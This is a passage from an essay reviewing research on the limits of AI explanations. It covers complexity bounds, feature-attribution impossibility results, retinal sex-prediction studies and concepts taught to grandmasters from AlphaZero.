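Suzuki and Wang show why the theorem is about the complexity of the answers and not that of the rule that generates them. They construct a task in which the true probabilities follow a simple formula, except that two of the answers are very slightly more or less likely than the formula implies. Any program that computes the true probabilities has to identify one of those two answers, and the task can be designed so that this takes arbitrarily many bits. Yet an AI that uses only the simple formula performs almost perfectly. A rule can therefore be enormously complex in ways that hardly affect performance, and that complexity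 doesn't force an explanation to be long.

### One patient and a million patients

A yes-or-no diagnosis contains about one bit of information, so for a single patient the inequality holds even for an explanation of zero length. The sentence "The model gives this patient a 92% chance of having cancer" is a complete explanation for one patient, because anyone can calculate the probability of both answers from it, which is all the definition requires. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses repeating the prediction as an example of an explanation that is perfectly faithful but obviously useless. A doctor who asks why the model gave 92% wants a reason, and the theorem has no bearing on whether a short one exists.

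The theorem matters when one explanation has to cover many patients. Treat the records of a million patients as a single input and their million diagnoses as a single answer. The figures that follow are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose the correct diagnoses have a complexity of 400,000 bits given the records, and the model's total surprise is 100,000 bits. That is 0.1 bits per patient, as if it gave the right diagnosis a probability of 93% every time. Ignoring the constant, the inequality becomes

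100,000 + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ 400,000

The logarithmic term is only about 36 bits, so a complete explanation needs about 300,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, as in basic ASCII, that is about 43,000 characters.

This is the length of a long chapter. At the averages Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, it would take about 40 minutes to read. Remembering it would be much harder, because the shortest possible explanation has no redundancy and would look like random characters. For comparison, the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. A version in ordinary sentences would be easier to follow but considerably longer. Still, if this were a real diagnostic model, the theorem would not prevent a determined doctor from reading a complete explanation of it.

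Large language models are far bigger. As Suzuki and Wang note, a model's own code and parameters are a complete explanation of its behaviour, so nobody needs a longer one. But a model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which is small by today's standards, has 56 billion bits of parameters. Someone reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need 14 years to finish. We can't tell from the theorem how much shorter a complete explanation of such a model could be.

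### When an explanation has to be long

Randomness in the answers doesn't make the explanation longer. If a million diagnoses were coin tosses, their complexity would be about a million bits, but even the best possible model would have a total surprise of a million bits, so the explanation could be empty. The coding argument also works for an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the shortest program for calculating those probabilities. The explanation therefore has to be long only if the predictable part of the disease is complicated. This fits Rudin's view that simple models do well when outcomes are noisy. The pneumonia GAM is a complete explanation of itself, and it predicted deaths about as well as its rivals.

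For a real task, nobody can establish that the answers are complex enough for the theorem to apply. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for all data. If someone finds a 400,000-bit program that produces the diagnoses, the complexity is at most 400,000 bits, but a much shorter program might exist. The theorem requires a guarantee that the complexity is *at least* some figure. Suzuki and Wang accept this and instead hypothesize that writing good text is a complex task, because nobody managed to automate it before large language models. Like Crook and colleagues' argument about images and language, this hypothesis is based on history, not on the theorem.

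The constant k causes another difficulty when the reader is a person. It grows with the length of the interpreter, which has to contain all the knowledge needed to understand the explanation. "Aortic stenosis" is 15 characters long, but a cardiologist learns as much from it as a layperson would from several pages. If the interpreter is a program that stands in for a specialist's training, it could easily be longer than 300,000 bits, in which case the calculation above guarantees nothing. An expert might need only a much shorter text if they already know the patterns the model uses. Teaching experts new concepts could shorten explanations in the same way.

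Short explanations can also be useless. Kolmogorov complexity does not include a program's running time, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. In chess, an extreme case, a short program could find the best move in any position by trying every possible continuation, so the best moves have very low complexity. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a short and complete explanation of a perfect chess player. But being told to try every continuation would teach a grandmaster nothing, and no computer could finish the calculation.

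### Whether governance should assume incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang conclude that institutions should design AI governance on the premise that "the faithfulness of AI explanations is always incomplete." For large language models this is a sensible default, since nobody has a complete explanation short enough to read and the theorem gives some reason to doubt that one exists. But "always" is too strong, because the theorem applies only to complex tasks. A hospital that assumed every explanation must be incomplete might not look for something like the pneumonia GAM. The theorem also doesn't set a cut-off for "short". A complete explanation that fills a thousand pages is no use in a consultation, but a team of auditors could divide it up, as programmers do with the Linux kernel.

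*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) had already used Kolmogorov complexity to reach a similar conclusion. It proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from the model on some input. If a short program agreed with the model everywhere, it would be a short program for the model, so the model would not be complex. From this Rao derives a "trilemma" for regulators, who cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. They can limit how complex an AI may be, set standards for how much error an explanation may contain, or accept that people won't understand some systems.

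The weak point is the word "negligible". Rao's theorem shows that a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere, but one that is wrong about one scan in a billion would satisfy most hospitals. Rao argues that the error grows as models become more complex, but the proof's lower bound on the error depends on how far apart two different outputs are, not on the model's complexity. The same paper also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover a limited range of cases, or if the data vary in only a few independent ways, even when each case has a thousand measurements. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may require something impossible, but the duty Rao quotes, that users can interpret a system's output, doesn't call for a complete explanation.

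Suzuki and Wang also call incomplete explanations "unfaithful", but an explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still be entirely true. Whether a model for chest X-rays responds to the hospital's label is a yes-or-no question, so a true answer takes one bit, however complex the model is. For many purposes in medicine, a reliable answer to a question like that would be more useful than a complete explanation. Some of the most popular methods can't be trusted to answer such questions reliably.

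### What feature scores cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied whether people can use feature scores to predict how a model would respond to a small change in one input. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties: the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, and if the model is a GAM, each input's score depends only on that input's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

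Suppose a model predicts risk from a single blood value, and it gives a patient a risk of 25% when its average prediction is 10%. SHAP has to give the blood value 15 points, whether the predicted risk rises or falls as the value increases from there. A doctor who takes the positive score as a reason to lower the value could raise the predicted risk. With more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues produce the same effect by changing the model's predictions for inputs far from the patient's. They can construct a model that combines any score with any behaviour near the patient's inputs.

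So no rule for reading the scores can beat guessing on every model. If a rule detects a rising risk at least 80% of the time on every model where the risk rises, it also reports a rise at least 80% of the time on some model where the risk falls. The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a rich family of functions, including ones made of straight pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that some comparison cases have a value for that input well away from the patient's.

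A theoretical worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They tested whether the scores showed which way the output would move when an input increased, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. On the tables, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the patient's own values. On images, all the methods were about as accurate as guessing. The networks were small and none of the images were medical scans, but it is hard to see why larger networks would be easier to read this way.

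Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers every kind of explanation but only rules out complete ones. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies even to someone who wants a single fact about the model, though it covers only one family of methods. It doesn't depend on the task being complex or the model being accurate. It holds as long as the network could have learned something complicated, even if it learned something simple, because no one can tell from the scores alone which it learned.

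Knowing in advance that the model is simple can solve the problem. For a linear model, all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested give the right answer. Günther and colleagues extend this to other models by asking whether an explanation rules out at least one pattern of predictions for other patients. For decision trees, SHAP does so only if the trees' depth is limited. SHAP also fails for GAMs whose curves can have any number of steps. It correctly reports the height of each curve at the patient's value, relative to the average, but the curve could jump to any other height just beyond that value. A doctor can see whether it does by looking at the whole graph.

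Günther and colleagues also find that a short explanation can be informative even for arbitrarily deep trees if it is a rule with no exceptions. An example is "the model classifies every patient over 80 with a temperature above 39°C as high risk." If the rule held for only 99% of such patients, and nothing else limited the model's complexity, the model could still make any predictions at all for a given list of other patients. So a partial explanation can be reliable, but somebody has to verify that it holds in every case it covers.

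Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature scores can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods, including SHAP, give weight to inputs with no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a blood test depends on both the disease and a drift in the laboratory's equipment. A good model will subtract the drift, so the drift gets a score even though it is unrelated to the disease. The score correctly describes the model, but a doctor could easily mistake it for a fact about the disease.

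Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: change the input and see what the model does. They calculate how many trials this takes if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. When small changes to one input can shift the output by more than 1%, five random trials detect this in over 90% of models, with no false alarms. Testing a watermark of ten pixels takes about 20,000 trials, because the pixels may matter only in combination. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test a whole X-ray this way. Someone also has to suspect the watermark before testing for it, and the team that rejected the neural networks for pneumonia was worried about patterns nobody had thought of.

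## Retinal photographs that reveal a patient's sex to a model but not to doctors

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows whether the patient is male or female. Ophthalmologists have been examining retinas since the middle of the 19th century and had no reason to suspect this. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) discovered it while working on heart disease, and reported it in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate risk factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking. For sex, the AUROC was 0.97 on both groups of patients held out of training, which means that given a random pair of eyes, one male and one female, the network would pick the male one 97% of the time. Other researchers later gave 26 ophthalmologists the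 same choice, and the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Nobody needs this ability in a clinic, but it is an unusually clear test case because the right answer is in the patient's record and doesn't depend on any doctor's reading of the image.

Poplin's test patients came from the same two sources as the training data, so the result didn't show how well such a network would do elsewhere. Korot and colleagues (2021) built another network with a Google tool that requires no programming. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, its AUROC was 0.93 and its accuracy 86.5% on photographs from the UK Biobank, the British health study that had also supplied its training images. On patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from eyes with disease of the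 fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for those eyes and 85.4% for the others. The fovea may therefore carry part of the signal, although disease could interfere in other ways too. The network can't rely only on fine detail, because it also correctly classified 77% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

### Features that people had already named

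Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tried to predict sex from retinal photographs without a deep network. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young volunteers in Japan and measured features ophthalmologists already had names for, including the colour around the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the shape of the disc, and the angles and curves of the main blood vessels. A logistic regression on seven of these measurements reached an AUROC of 0.78.

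A doctor can read this model and connect it to anatomy. A redder retina counts towards "male", probably because men have a thinner choroid, the layer behind the retina, so its large vessels show through more. Arteries that run closer to the centre of the retina count towards "female", which fits earlier evidence that women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball.

The regression's simplicity explains almost none of the gap between 0.78 and 0.97. When Yamashita and colleagues gave the same measurements to a random forest, which nobody can easily read, it reached only 0.79. A support vector machine, another complex method, reached 0.74. The regression fell short because the measurements contain only part of the signal.

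The small sample might also have held it back. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the same team reports an AUROC of 0.80 with 42 measurements from 1,653 adults aged 40 or over. The two groups differ in age, so the comparison is rough, but about fifteen times as many eyes and a longer list of measurements added only 0.02. That makes missing knowledge a better explanation than the small sample. Requiring named inputs today would lower the AUROC by at least 0.13 compared with Korot's network, and by more compared with Poplin's. The loss is temporary only if people can find and name the remaining features.

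Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) describe how hard that is in a reply with the same title as Yamashita's first paper. Colleagues had offered them many theories about what such networks detect, including a whimsical one about traces of mascara. They tested whether their own network, which was 82.9% accurate, relied on a patchwork among the light-sensing cells. Women might have this patchwork because each of their cells normally switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork, which means a network that relied on it should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female.

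Dieck and colleagues then marked the fovea and the optic disc by hand in 15,000 photographs. The sizes and positions of these structures barely distinguished men from women. Next, they covered parts of each image to see what changed the network's output. This led them to the vessels around the disc, where they found that the angles between vessels differed between men and women. They taught this rule to 210 people in an online quiz with 50 practice images, but the average score afterwards was only 54%. They concluded that the network uses other features that remain "unknown or even unconceivable to us."

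### From a network's pictures to hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) took a more systematic approach in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They used explanation tools only to generate ideas, then tested those ideas on a separate set of photographs.

In the first phase, the researchers trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex. Its AUROC was 0.66 on new images from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on either set.

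In the second phase, Delavari and colleagues examined heat maps, which mainly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. Poplin's heat maps had similarly marked the disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. Because a heat map doesn't show how the disc differs between the sexes, the team also had a program alter photographs step by step until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions acquired thick, tube-like structures and a sharper disc, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. From these pictures, the team wrote down 14 hypotheses that could be checked with a measurement, such as "the total length of the vessels is greater in males."

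The third phase tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. The fourth tested those nine on another 400, with a correction for running several tests, and five held up. The table gives the effect sizes, which are the differences between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex.

| Feature | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Held in retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
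| More vessel branching points in males | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in males | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc in males | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in males | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels in males | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in males | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More of the lower outer quarter covered by vessels in males | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
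| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in females | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More of the whole retina covered by vessels in males | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

The third phase needed new photographs because a network can learn patterns that occur in its training images only by chance. If the men in the training set happened to have larger optic discs than the women, the network would learn that difference and the altered pictures would show it. A test on the same photographs would then confirm it, even if men in general did not have larger discs.

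The fourth phase was needed because the third involved 14 tests. If none of the 14 differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Selecting the differences that pass in a small sample also exaggerates their size. Every effect in the table shrank on retesting, and the difference in vessel coverage across the whole retina fell from 0.59 to almost zero. A study that stopped after the third phase would have reported nine discoveries, four of which failed on retesting.

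The five that survived aren't equally well supported. The corrected p-values for vessel length and coverage of the upper outer quarter were 0.045 and 0.048, just under the threshold. The 500 photographs in the last two phases came from 367 patients, so some people contributed both eyes, and treating those as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. All 500 came from the Vancouver hospital, which had supplied part of the training data and whose images had no record of ethnicity. The retest therefore guards against chance findings, but not against findings peculiar to that hospital's patients. The dark area around the disc has the best independent support, since Yamashita and colleagues had already found lower green and blue intensities there in men.

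### Teaching the features to people

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to use the new features they had found. The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images each saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the male eye in each pair. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs, each followed by the right answer. Finally, they judged 100 pairs without feedback.

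The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the non-experts' from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas made no difference before or after. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, another task in which the hard part was finding the feature. Novices did as well as professionals at this job, which was thought to take years to learn, once researchers had identified a simple visual cue and explained it to them.

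Choosing the male eye from a random pair is exactly what the AUROC measures, so these scores can be set beside the networks':

| | Male eye chosen from a pair |
| --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| Delavari's network, public collection | 66% |
| Delavari's network, Vancouver hospital | 73% |
| Korot's network, UK Biobank | 93% |
| Poplin's network | 97% |

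Pairs are easier to judge than single photographs. If the scores follow a bell curve, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is still better than the 54% in Dieck's quiz.

Delavari and colleagues note that the trained people did about as well as the network, and consider this consistent with the people having learned everything the team had extracted from it. That is possible, but the people and the network could also score equally well by classifying different eyes correctly. In Dieck's quiz, the photographs that people classified most reliably were not noticeably the ones the network was most confident about.

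It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the five features. Going by the effect sizes in the retest, someone who always chose the eye with more branching points would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five features perfectly would give roughly 65% if they were independent, and probably less, because four of them describe the same network of vessels. Yet people reached 66% after 15 minutes. Perhaps they judged the vessels better than the measuring software did, or the test photographs were easier. They may also have learned unlisted cues from the practice pairs. A comparison group that practised with feedback but never heard about the features would have helped settle this.

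### How much of the signal is still missing

The five features fall far short of explaining an AUROC of 0.97, partly because Delavari's team was explaining a much weaker network. Poplin's network was trained on about 540 times as many images, and the pictures from Delavari's network could not show anything a network learns only from the other 1.8 million. Poplin's heat maps have the same problem because they came from smaller, less accurate models than the ones that scored 0.97.

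Delavari and colleagues also did not check whether their network used the five features. They showed that male and female eyes differ, but to show that the network relied on the darkness around the disc, they would have had to lighten that area in the photographs and see whether the output changed.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google trained an image generator to redraw a retinal photograph with one visual attribute made stronger or weaker, and kept the attributes that changed a sex classifier's output. One was how clearly the vessels in the choroid showed, with more visible vessels making the output more "male". None of Delavari's 14 hypotheses mentioned these vessels. Lang and colleagues thought the finding contradicted earlier research and might be specific to the UK Biobank, but it agrees with Yamashita's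 finding that male retinas are redder. Short-sightedness might account for both results, because it changes the shape of the eye and how much of the choroid is visible.

In the same study, which covered eight tasks and three kinds of medical image, experts could also see some attributes changing in an animation but could not clearly describe them. Some of the missing features may also be visible but hard to describe. A doctor might learn to recognise them from enough redrawn images without having a word for them, though nobody in these studies has tried to teach the sex signal that way.

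### Later studies

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched male and female patients with diabetic eye damage on age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their better network reached an AUROC of 0.75 at predicting sex. Its heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggests that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the centre of the retina, and men of abnormal vessel growth. If true, this would matter for treatment, but the idea has only reached the second of the four phases. In the earlier study, nine of the 14 ideas that reached that phase failed one of the next two. Also, a region that helps a network tell the sexes apart is not necessarily one where either sex is at greater risk.

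The signal also appears in models that were not trained to find it. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) tested several foundation models, which are trained on large image collections for general use, and found that sex could be predicted well from all of them. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, got weaker results with simple readouts on two small datasets, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73, but showed that even a signal this weak can affect a diagnosis.

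Sharma removed the information about age and sex from the models' internal activity and retrained a simple glaucoma classifier on what was left. On one dataset, the AUROC for glaucoma fell by 0.008 to 0.022, depending on the model. This drop could mean that the classifier had been using age and sex as a shortcut, or that glaucoma changes the eye in some of the same ways as ageing. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of patients, one with glaucoma and one without, who were of the same sex and nearly the same age. If the drop had occurred because glaucoma resembles ageing, removing the information should still have lowered the AUROC. It made no measurable difference, so the original drop was probably due to a shortcut. For one model, RETFound, part of the drop remained when Sharma matched patients on age alone, and disappeared only when they were matched on sex as well. That classifier's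 glaucoma scores had depended partly on the patient's sex, which an ophthalmologist could not have seen in the same photographs.

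## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male retinas from female ones could only guess at first. Chess grandmasters are already the best humans at their task, so they are a harder test of whether people can learn what a superhuman system has learned. Unlike in most medical comparisons, nobody disputes that the machine is better, because programs have been able to beat world champions since the late 1990s. Players can also check a move by exploring what happens next, whereas a doctor who overrules a diagnostic model may wait years to find out who was right.

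Researchers have studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, more closely than any other program. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and the expected result of the game. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue and chooses the most promising line of play. Earlier programs relied on human chess knowledge that programmers wrote into them, but AlphaZero started with only the rules, so if it contains human ideas, it must have learned them independently.

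### Human ideas in a machine that never saw a human game

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Other researchers had already found human concepts in image and language networks, but those networks had learned from data that people produced. The 2021 preprint adds that none of those networks outperformed people.

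The main tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer of the network by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the total predicted a concept, such as whether the player is in check or how safe the king is. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 others. They fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network, training has made the concept easier to read from the network.

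Many concepts passed this test. For most of them, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. After about 128,000 steps, the values were close to the ones beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. AlphaZero learned the importance of material (the total value of the pieces) first, and of king safety and mobility later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, described a similar order from watching games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, mainly because it judged material better.

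But AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed as it trained, whereas the human range widened over the centuries. In the oldest recorded games, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, while AlphaZero at first gave every first move equal weight. Separate training runs also ended up with different preferences. In one famous opening, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 93% and another gave it 6%, although experts consider that reply and its main rival equally good. Some of what researchers find inside one copy of AlphaZero may therefore be specific to that copy rather than true of chess in general.

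Olah conjectured that networks get harder to read again once they pass human level, and a few of the probe results fit this. During training, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from the network and then harder. Its material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports a similar contrast between layers in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%.

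There are more ordinary explanations for the deeper representations that Lomasov and colleagues call "alien". A strong player should outgrow Stockfish 8's formula for threats. The last layers also have to produce a move, and may drop information no longer needed for that. Still, McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers. Probes help little with these patterns because they can only find concepts that someone has already defined. They also show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

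### Searching for concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that people had not defined. They picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. Earlier research had mostly studied the overlap, but they wanted the part of M outside H, which they write as M − H.

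The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Any idea that explains the difference in moves is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights like those in a probe, that gives the chosen line a higher score at every step:

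v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here v is the vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Of all the vectors that fit, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some margin.)

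Suppose a layer had only four numbers, (2, 5, 1, 0) for the chosen line and (2, 1, 1, 3) for the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0) would give the lines scores of 5 and 1, so the "concept" would be whatever the second number measures.

The main layer in the study has 16,384 numbers, so it is easy to find a vector that separates a few lines of play but may mean nothing in any other position. The researchers therefore used two filters.

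The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They collected other positions where the concept's vector also separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They then took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the positions, and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help the weaker version find the final version's move in positions it has not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

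For the concepts shown in the paper, students learned much faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved a student's results on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play would have.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns of network activity in human games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

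### Evidence that the machine knows something extra

The novelty filter relies on AlphaZero's games containing something that human games lack. To check this, Schut and colleagues ran positions from both kinds of game through the network and calculated the rank of the numbers in each layer, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If two numbers always rise and fall together, they add only one to the rank. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. At the layer that outputs the moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero and 6,544 for grandmasters. The raw descriptions of the board had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so the gap doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero's positions being more varied.

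This evidence is only suggestive. The rank counts every independent direction, including those unrelated to playing well. AlphaZero also trained entirely on its own games, so its network may encode positions from those games in finer detail. And grandmasters can know about a pattern that is missing from their games, perhaps because they dislike the risk or their opponents avoid it. A better test is whether the best players find the ideas new and can learn to use them.

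### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the study all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, counting the repeated ones twice. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, so unlike the people in the retinal experiment, they had to work out what to look for from examples alone.

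| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The published paper lists the fourth grandmaster's score as 7 out of 15, but it also reports an improvement of 6 points, which fits the 44% in the preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023). Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 after.

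The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Eight positive whole-number changes, two negative ones and three zeros that average 0.85 must have a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is probably still not just luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies.

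### One concept that a grandmaster learned, and others that nobody did

One grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on a concept that the paper illustrates with two puzzles. In the first, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and carries on developing the other pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but loses if it isn't.

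In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. In one continuation, it offers a pawn five moves later by advancing it from in front of its own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster could explain the queen move, which stopped a knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared for the later advance. The grandmaster called the advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They admit that it's unclear what makes these positions a single concept for AlphaZero. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. It is much less alien than a concept that no human could express, although one of the world's best players still missed it.

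The failures are harder to interpret. Schut and colleagues suggest that the final puzzles may have been harder, some concepts may be less teachable, or the grandmasters may have overthought their answers. With only four puzzles before and four after, one hard puzzle could hide an improvement.

Some plans are also difficult to generalise from a few examples. In another position from the study, White's queen and rooks are lined up against an exposed king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A player could fully understand the plan in this position and still not recognise another position where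 it applies.

The method does not describe the concepts in words. Schut and colleagues argue that any description will resemble existing concepts, because existing words come from existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Language models such as ChessGPT can comment on chess in ordinary language, but commentary based on existing chess writing could easily miss ideas that players have no word for.

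### What caused the improvement

The study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, rather than the specific concepts. They think this is less likely with top players, who already search for such moves. That is plausible, but the puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. Learning that the obvious move was often wrong could have helped the grandmasters solve one or two more puzzles.

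The experiment with the network students included the right comparison, since some of them trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students who trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The grandmasters needed a comparison group for the same reason. A few of them could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from other concepts before taking the same final test.

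An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In some positions, another move might be nearly as good, so a player who learned to predict AlphaZero's moves would score better without necessarily playing better. A more informative test would have measured how much each answer reduced the player's chances of winning, or whether the grandmasters' results improved in real games.

It is also unclear how much examining AlphaZero's internals helped the grandmasters learn. The researchers used what they found to choose which positions to show, but the grandmasters saw only moves, like the Go players Filan described. They might have learned just as much from positions chosen by a simpler rule, such as those where AlphaZero and strong humans disagree most.

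The study also leaves open whether AlphaZero has concepts that people cannot learn. The first filter kept only concepts that a weaker "student" network could learn from a few examples. The other 97.6% could include ideas the student already knew, accidents of a single position, and deep knowledge that is very hard to teach. The student was also a version of AlphaZero, so a concept that was easy for it might be hard for a person, and vice versa. The study shows at most that the best human players can learn some superhuman knowledge.

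### Learning from moves in Go

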